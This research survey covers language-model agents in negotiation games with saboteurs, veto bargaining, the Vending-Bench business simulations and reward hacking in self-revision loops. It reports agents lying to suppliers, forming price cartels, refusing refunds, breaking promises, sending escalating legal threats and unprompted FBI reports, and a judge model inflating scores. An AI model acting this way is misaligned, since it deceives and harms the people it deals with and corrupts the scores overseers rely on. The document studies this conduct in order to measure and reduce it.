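The researchers first gave the agents their scores with a short definition and no advice on how to use them. They then added instructions telling agents that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, but that they should be suspicious of the same deal from a distrusted party. The instructions also told proposers that a saboteur's vote might already be lost, so they should satisfy everyone else.

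The table shows how often the agents reached a deal. The trust scores in the second and third rows come from the free-form method.

| Condition | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Scores only | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Scores and instructions | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
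| Instructions, every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Instructions, random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

Without instructions, no method of forming trust scores significantly raised the agreement rate. With instructions, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than with no trust scores in all six combinations of method and setting. Gemini's agreement rate did not change significantly in the main setting and rose by at most 16 points in the other.

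Scores alone may still have helped Gemini a little. In the setting with one hard bargainer, all three methods raised its agreement rate by 6.5 to 12 points. These gains are not statistically significant, but if they are real, Gemini may have needed the instructions less than Grok did.

Bare scores may even have lowered Grok's agreement rate, which in the same setting was 45.5% without scores, 35.5% with the beta system and 37.0% with the rubric. One possible reason is that the scores made agents more suspicious. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found a similar effect in a game where agents only had to agree on a number and had no preference about which one. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents with no saboteurs reached valid agreement in 75.4% of games when the prompt did not mention saboteurs, but in 59.1% when it said there might be some. When saboteurs were added, most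 of the additional failures came from running out of time rather than from agreeing on an invalid number.

#### Fixed and random scores

The instructions might have raised agreement just by encouraging agents to settle. Sarker and colleagues therefore ran two controls with the same instructions but uninformative scores. In one, every party's score stayed at 0.5, and in the other, the software drew new random scores before each round.

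Neither control significantly raised agreement, and the fixed scores lowered it by about five points in three of the four cases. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement was higher with real free-form scores than with random ones, by 13 points for Grok and 19 for Gemini. This is good evidence that the information in the scores matters.

However, random scores still raised Grok's agreement by 5 and 10 points in the two settings, about two-fifths of the gain from real free-form scores. These increases could be due to chance or to the instructions, which tell an agent to accept a trusted proposer's deal. Random scores sometimes mark a proposer as trusted, while a score of 0.5 never does. A third control that gives every party a high score, including the saboteur, would show whether general trust is enough to raise agreement.

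#### Reusing the same scores

The instructions could also have helped agents form better scores, because agents that settle more often leave a different record. To separate this effect from better use of the scores, the researchers replayed the negotiations. They gave Grok agents that had the instructions the scores that Grok had formed without instructions.

| Method, one hard bargainer | Scores only | Same scores with instructions | Own scores with instructions |
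|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Almost all of the gain came from using the existing scores differently. Agents that formed their own scores under the instructions did not do significantly better than agents given the replayed scores. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, and these increases could be due to chance. The researchers did not run the replay with Gemini.

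Sarker and colleagues call this unused potential the trust–agreement gap. They define it as the difference between a model's actual agreement rate and the highest rate it could reach with the same scores, given the best instructions for using them. Nobody can test every possible instruction, so the replay gives only a lower bound on the gap. For Grok with the beta system, that bound is 30.5 points. About ten of those points only bring Grok back to the agreement rate it had without any scores, because bare scores had lowered it.

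The definition also counts every agreement as a success, so an instruction that made agents accept terrible deals from trusted parties would raise the highest possible rate and make the gap look larger. That did not happen here, as free-form scores with instructions raised the honest parties' average surplus by 28% in the main setting and 45% in the other.

Cosentino and colleagues similarly found that car sellers who knew the buyer's priorities failed to use them to get better deals. The final contracts also depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued.

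### Why agents rejected acceptable deals

Without trust scores, Grok's hard bargainers in the main setting rejected 80.9% of the proposals that cleared their fallback value, and Gemini's rejected 72.3%. In many failed rounds, an honest party proposed a deal that all four honest parties could accept, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. When agents had trust scores, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed rounds and up to 48% of Grok's.

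The reasoning traces contain two main arguments for these rejections. The first is that there is still time to get a better deal. On the eighth of 15 turns, one agent wrote that it was "way too early to settle". Another rejected a deal worth 77 points to try for one worth 92.

Suppose the agent's fallback value is 67 points. Accepting the deal brings a surplus of 10 points, while the better deal, worth 92, would bring 25. If holding out leads to either the better deal or no deal, it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 40% chance of working. But on average, the best deal a hard bargainer could get with terms all honest parties could accept was worth only about 83 points. A deal worth 92 therefore probably could not pass unless another party accepted less than its fallback value or the saboteur voted for it.

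Hard bargainers can also easily underestimate the risk of waiting. Each can reason that several proposals remain, but a deal fails if just one of them joins the saboteur in rejecting it. When Grok and Gemini did agree in the main setting without trust scores, they took 12 to 13 turns on average. Slow concessions can also lose deals between two parties, but here one party's delay loses the deal for three others as well.

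For the honest parties as a group, holding out longer brought more failures and did not noticeably improve the deals that passed. Dividing their average surplus by the agreement rate gives about 18.9 points per completed deal for Grok without trust scores and 18.7 with free-form scores and instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of rounds without trust scores and had a surplus of 18.5 points per deal. These averages cover all four honest parties, so a hard bargainer could have gained at the others' expense.

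DeepSeek's result also shows that instructions to bargain hard do not make deadlock inevitable, since its agents had the same prompts and faced a saboteur too. However, in most tests the saboteur ran on the same model as the honest parties, so a model's agreement rate depends partly on how well that model obstructs. When the researchers swapped the Grok and Gemini saboteurs, agreement changed by at most 6.5 points, far too little to explain DeepSeek's lead.

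#### Assuming that a deal is already lost

The second argument is that a deal will fail whatever the agent does. One Gemini agent reasoned that a distrusted party would probably reject the deal, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote". The agent misunderstood the rules. A deal passes if only the saboteur rejects it, so the agent's own vote could decide the outcome.

A Grok agent expected two other parties to reject a deal again, so it saw no point in accepting it. One of the two accepted, but the round ended without a deal. Agents can cause the failure they predict in this way, and knowing who the saboteur is can make this more likely if they treat the saboteur's rejection as final.

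The deciding holdouts usually identified the saboteur correctly, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's vote to reject made their own vote decisive.

Proposers made better use of the scores. Without trust scores, at most 13% of the proposals examined were designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. This rose to 19–37% with scores alone and 41–52% with instructions added. But better proposals did not help enough when hard bargainers kept rejecting them.

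In the replay, Grok's hard bargainers argued in 62% of their decisions to settle that the saboteur would keep blocking, compared with 35% when they had only the scores. Gemini's hard bargainers set their trust aside in 74% to 94% of the cases where their vote blocked a deal. They tended to reason that a hard bargainer should reject the offer even if it trusted the proposer. The instructions on trust may therefore have influenced Gemini less than the instructions to bargain hard.

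### High agreement rates can hide bad deals

A negotiation can fail through a bad agreement as well as through a holdout. Grok reached more agreements without reasoning than with it, but many of them left a party below its fallback value. The table covers the main setting without trust scores. Surplus is the honest parties' average over all rounds, with failed rounds counted as zero.

| Model | Agreements | Bad deals as a share of agreements | Rounds with a valid deal | Surplus |
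|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% | 17.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% | 15.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 8.56 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 7.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% | 7.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% | 4.82 |

The percentage of bad deals that Sarker and colleagues report must be a share of agreements rather than of all rounds, although they do not say so. Grok without reasoning reached 133 agreements in 200 rounds, and 61 bad deals out of 133 gives the reported 45.9%, which no whole number of rounds out of 200 can give. This leaves 72 valid deals, or 36.0% of rounds, compared with 83 for Grok with reasoning.

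Ranking the models by agreement rate is misleading. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed almost every time but earned the honest parties the lowest surplus of all. Gemini agreed less than half as often and earned them almost twice as much.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Grok and Gemini with reasoning because these models respected their fallback values and their agreement rates left room for improvement. The main findings on trust therefore come from the two reasoning models most prone to deadlock. For DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning, trust scores hardly changed the agreement rate, which was already close to 100%.

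*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, separately measures how much of the possible surplus agents obtain and how often they agree when no worthwhile deal exists, rather than relying on a single agreement rate.

### Compromises that never reached a vote

In Sarker and colleagues' game, agents often voted down good proposals. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied an earlier failure, in which the party that controls the ballot never puts a good proposal to a vote. The study is small and has a single author, and its games have no repeated rounds, so it provides no evidence about learning from history.

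Three representatives, all played by the same model, each try to get the best payoff for their own group. One of them makes the only final offer, and all three vote on it. If the offer fails, the groups receive their fallback values.

Ali first compared majority voting with unanimity, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted but exactly one available plan would have benefited every group. Each game ran under both rules, with two ways of showing the earlier messages, which gives 24 votes per rule. Under majority voting, 15 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited every group.

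The veto therefore protected the minority, but it also produced deadlock in 22 of the 24 cases. The proposer put the compromise to a vote only twice, so the voters were not to blame for the deadlocks.

#### Showing how many groups gain

Ali then ran 60 simpler games under unanimity with Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had four plans, two of which benefited every group. The plan with the highest payoff for the proposer's group hurt another group. In all 60 games, that other group's representative asked for a specific plan that benefited every group before the proposer made an offer.

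In one example, the payoffs were:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer chose the plan worth 77 points to its group. The requesting party voted no because its own group would have lost nine points, and the proposer's group ended up with 41 points instead of the 57 it would have earned by offering the other compromise. The choice was a mistake even for a selfish player, as it was for the agents in Yao and colleagues' game that took more than they had agreed to take.

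Two copies of the proposer made an offer in each game. Both saw all the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. With this count, 31 of 60 games ended in a deal benefiting everyone, compared with 6 of 60 without it, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5).

The voters never saw these counts, and they voted strictly according to their payoffs. All 37 offers that benefited everyone passed, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 offers that would have hurt its group. Because there was only one offer, a voter had no reason to hold out for a better one, as the hard bargainers did.

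The counts improved the proposer's choices a lot, but only to about the level of random choice. With the counts, it offered a plan that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so picking at random would have averaged 30. Without the counts, it chose the plan that hurt the requesting party 54 times, even though it had all the information it needed to expect a veto.

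The experiment also doesn't show that the proposer understood the vote any better, because it could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked with a three. When it had the counts, it did not consistently choose the plan that paid its own group more. It chose that plan 14 times and the requested compromise 17 times.

A simpler remedy, which Ali did not test, would be to put the requesting party's plan to a vote automatically. In all 60 Qwen games, the ballot would then have included a plan that benefited everyone. This would not have helped GPT-4.1 under unanimity, because the other two representatives did not propose the compromise in any of their 24 counteroffers.

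## Profit, variance and broken promises in long-running agent loops

An agent that runs a business makes thousands of decisions before anyone adds up the profit. It bases later decisions on the results of earlier ones, such as a sale or a late delivery, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested language models on such a task by having them run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses.

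### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine. It looks for wholesalers online, orders products from them by email and sets prices. A second model stocks the machine and collects cash on the agent's instructions. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. Every step is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep doing simple things correctly for a long time.

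A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each run is one round with many turns, and nothing carries over to the next run. The agent's prompt holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one). To keep older information, the agent can write to a scratchpad, save facts under labels, or store text in a database that it can search by meaning.

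The score is the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the cash still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model ran five times, and one person played once for comparison.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Runs that increased net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
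| Human player | $844 | $844 | 344 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476, its starting money minus $24 in fees. Net worth therefore makes an agent that gives up in the first weeks look almost as good as one that nearly breaks even.

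### Success on every attempt

A stricter measure of reliability is whether an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

The result changes if failures are concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but it will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Its owner can also identify the task it fails and stop assigning it, which isn't possible when failures are random.

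Backlund and Petersson published averages and worst runs, but their counts of successful runs allow a rough estimate of this stricter measure, the chance that a model succeeds twice in a row. Five runs form ten possible pairs. For o3-mini, both runs increased its net worth in six of those pairs, which gives an estimate of 60%. The same calculation gives 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Five runs are too few to establish that o3-mini was more reliable than Sonnet, but they show that a model can have more than twice another's average profit and still fail more often.

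### How runs derail

Most of the failures began when an agent told its helper to stock the machine too early. The agent gave the instruction on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, but the goods often arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for another explanation.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business was closing because of a system failure. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. It had begun searching for emergency contacts by message 190, and the run continued to message 1,076. Automatic reminders to continue with the mission did not help.

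Other models failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly severe legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions it was about to take without using the tools to take them.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it found that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine, and started selling again.

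Financial pressure was apparently not the main cause. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales did not rise, and the agent tended to do nothing but wait for the next day.

### Whether a full context window causes the failures

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not fully explain the models' failures. The prompt reaches its 30,000-token limit after some weeks, and then the oldest text drops out. If long inputs were the problem, models should get worse while the prompt is still growing. But across nine models, the correlation between the average day the prompt became full and the average day the model stopped selling was only 0.167.

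This correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its prompt filled up on day 111. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical, so its figures probably come from a single run.

The higher correlation does not prove that a full prompt causes failure, because both dates depend on how many messages a model uses per day. A model that uses fewer messages a day fills its prompt later and also gets further into the year before it reaches the 2,000-message cap.

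The results for individual models are clearer. Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, 24 days before its prompt was full, so lost history can't explain its typical failure. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its prompt was full, which shows that a full prompt doesn't stop an agent at once, though the agent may later need information that has dropped out of the prompt.

In a comparison of memory limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini performed worse when it could see more of its history. Each setting had only five runs, so the difference could well be due to chance, but it is similar to the results from the social dilemmas in which a longer record reduced cooperation.

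Later evidence from programming also suggests that length is only part of the problem. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed attempts by coding agents to fix real software bugs. In 63.7% of the longest quarter of attempts, the agent reached good code and then strayed from it, compared with 21.7% of the shortest quarter. Almost all of this difference came from agents that kept trying one change after another. These attempts are long by definition, so the confusion could cause the length as well as result from it.

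In about 10.6% of the failures, the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it with further changes. This share was the same for short and long attempts, so an agent can damage its work by continuing to revise it even when it has plenty of room left in its prompt.

### A harder test and steadier models

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs its business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or try to deliver something other than what they offered. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is now the bank balance at the end of the year.

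These results come from the leaderboard as it stood in late September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance | Spread | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 | 5% |

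The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is far smaller than either model's spread, so their order means little. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average of the six but also the smallest spread, which may suit an owner who needs a predictable income.

The best models no longer seem to break down as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In the original test, every model used its tools less as time passed, but Andon Labs report that the top models now work at a steady rate all year. The results for GPT-6 Astra support this. With five or six runs, none can have ended below about $9,600, even if the published spread is a standard error, which is smaller than the spread of individual runs.

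Even some fairly recent models do not perform steadily. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, finishing with an average of $35. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which contains the newest results, reports an average of $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of long-run reliability, but its headline score is an average over runs and excludes the cost of using the model. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 and GPT-6 Astra earned $1,087 more, but a simulated year costs $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead to $381.

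### Lies, cartels and refused refunds

As the agents became better at making money, Andon Labs reported more on how they made it. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got its competitors to agree on prices, which raised bottled water to $3. The agent also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When competitors were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. GPT-5.1, by contrast, trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid one that turned out to have gone out of business.

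Better cooperation between agents is not always good for people outside the group. In the pricing game of Tewolde and colleagues, two sellers who avoid undercutting each other count as a success, but a price cartel has the same structure and benefits sellers at their customers' expense. Memory and repeated contact can help agents keep such an agreement.

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models, each in six runs alone and four games against the other two. They counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's prompt at the time or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This is a sensible rule, because models often misremember prices, but it will miss some deception. The table combines these models with two earlier ones:

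| Model | Average balance when running alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
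| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched this invented price. On another occasion, the agent multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

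An agent that promises to withdraw a product but keeps selling it can profit from the broken promise. This makes GPT-6 Sol's broken promises different from most of the abandoned agreements in Yao and colleagues' purchasing game, where the agent that broke its word often ended up with nothing.

The instructions and rules probably encourage this behaviour. The prompt tells agents that only their bank balance at the end of the year counts, and a refund lowers that balance. Andon Labs lists the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. If refusing a refund doesn't affect later sales, refusing is the best choice for an agent trying only to maximise its score. A real shop that refused refunds would risk bad reviews and legal trouble.

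But the prompt contains no instruction to lie, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. The pressure to make money therefore does not fully explain why some agents lied.

#### Whether misconduct raises profits

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but made less profit. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found no cases of the deception or power-seeking seen in its predecessors. The misconduct returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

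Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs list among their robot tests. Lying to suppliers is unlikely to help on that benchmark, so the model may have been weaker at these tasks in general, and better behaviour did not necessarily cause its lower profits.

The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 has a similar problem. Opus 5.5 stopped joining cartels and earned $1,947 less on average, but giving up collusion can't explain the drop because both averages come from runs without competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links Opus 5's $11,182 to invented supplier bids, ignored complaints and broken agreements with rivals. The invented bids and ignored complaints could have contributed to that figure, but the broken agreements could not.

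The invented soda price shows that a lie can be profitable in a single case. Researchers would have to run the same model with and without a rule against lying to measure how much lies add to profit overall. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of lying, because the models also differ in how well they plan, haggle and choose products.

### When the score is another model's opinion

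In Vending-Bench, ordinary software counts the money, so an agent can't raise its balance by making its work look better. Many agent loops use a language model as the judge instead. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how quality changes when a model repeatedly revises its work to satisfy such a judge.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model graded an essay and suggested improvements, then another copy rewrote it, and each essay went through this loop five times. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old. The grading model scored conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, and also gave an overall score. The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric, and three of them graded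 each essay separately.

GPT-3.5's judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, the judge's scores were much higher than the human scores. At the last revision, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. This kind of failure is usually called reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing better at the task the score is supposed to measure.

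A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier versions or comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the essays about as people did, but its judgement went wrong when it had taken part in the revisions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge come to share a misreading of the rubric, so the judge rewards changes that do not improve the essay.

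The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and the human graders judged that its essays also improved in the later revisions. That is some evidence that stronger models have less of this problem, but it comes from only two models.

#### Changing a text and changing a policy

Repeated feedback can improve a single output, as in the essay experiment, or change an agent's policy, the rule it follows in new situations. In the 2023 balloon game, the rising price target affected the seller's policy by leading it to bargain harder with the next buyer. Grok 4.7 changed its policy in Vending-Bench when it wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

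A bad policy can do more damage than a bad essay, because people can read an essay before they use it, but an agent may apply a policy many times before anyone notices the problem. The agent's notes also remain available longer than the recent history in its prompt, so it can return to a policy after the reason for it is no longer in the prompt.

A loop can cause harm even when its score is accurate. Pan and colleagues cite a separate 2024 paper, whose first author is also named Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. Simulated readers found the tweets more engaging, but they became more toxic. The goal did not include avoiding toxicity, just as a vending agent's bank balance does not measure honesty. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how models learn from rewards, describes in-context reward hacking as a problem of loops in which the same model writes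 and judges. A more accurate judge would help with the essays, but it wouldn't make the tweets less toxic unless the score included toxicity.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

#### Giving the judge a different history

Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier revisions the author and the judge could see. When both saw one, or both saw three, the GPT-3.5 judge gave clearly higher scores than people did, and the gap was larger with three. When one saw one revision and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant.

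This remedy requires almost no extra resources. It is better supported than simply shortening the history, because the gap appeared even when both copies saw only one revision. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

#### Stopping before the work gets worse

Human graders' scores for depth, detail and style in GPT-3.5's essays stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few. Only the scores for grammar and punctuation kept improving. Stopping after one revision would therefore have kept most of the benefit and avoided the later decline, but nobody knew this until people had graded every version. A model judging its own progress would not have stopped, because the scores it gave remained high.

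Programmers can stop a loop more safely when they have a test that is independent of the model. The agent can save each version of its code and return to the one that passed the most tests. At best, this would prevent the 10.6% of failures in *Coherence Collapse* in which the agent spoiled a nearly correct fix. The real gain would be smaller because many of those fixes were not fully correct.

An agent that runs a business has no finished product to save, but software can watch for signs of a breakdown. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures the variety of an agent's recent tool calls by their entropy:

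entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of recent calls that went to one tool. The entropy is 0 if the agent used a single tool for its last eight calls, and 2 if it used four tools twice each. A sudden change in entropy can be a sign that the agent has started looping or trying things at random.

This measure could miss a failure like o3-mini's, since an agent that makes no tool calls produces nothing to measure. A count of messages without a tool call would have caught it within minutes. Such alarms should probably restart the agent or call a person instead of ending the run, because Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually recovered by itself.

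#### Counting failed runs in the score

Readers can switch the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard from the ordinary average to the geometric mean. For five runs, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five balances, and a single bad run lowers it much more than it lowers the ordinary average.

Suppose one agent ends all five runs with $10,000, while another ends four with $12,375 and one with $500. Both average $10,000, but the second agent's geometric mean is only about $6,500. If one of its balances were zero, its geometric mean would be zero too. The geometric mean therefore suits an owner who can't afford a bad year.

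A different scoring formula changes which model a buyer chooses and what developers try to improve, but it does not make an agent more reliable. It also does not address misconduct, because money earned by lying still counts the same as money earned honestly.

#### Setting limits on acceptable conduct

Under a hard limit, a run would count as a failure if the agent lied or broke a promise, however much it earned. Opus 5.5's behavior suggests that such a limit has to be broad, because the model consistently refused to join cartels but kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds.

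Requiring every run to meet this limit as well as make a profit sets a much higher standard. Suppose an agent makes a profit in 95% of its runs and lies in 20% of them, and the two are independent. It has a 66% chance of making a profit eight times in a row. But only 76% of its runs are both profitable and honest, so its chance of eight such runs in a row is about 11%.
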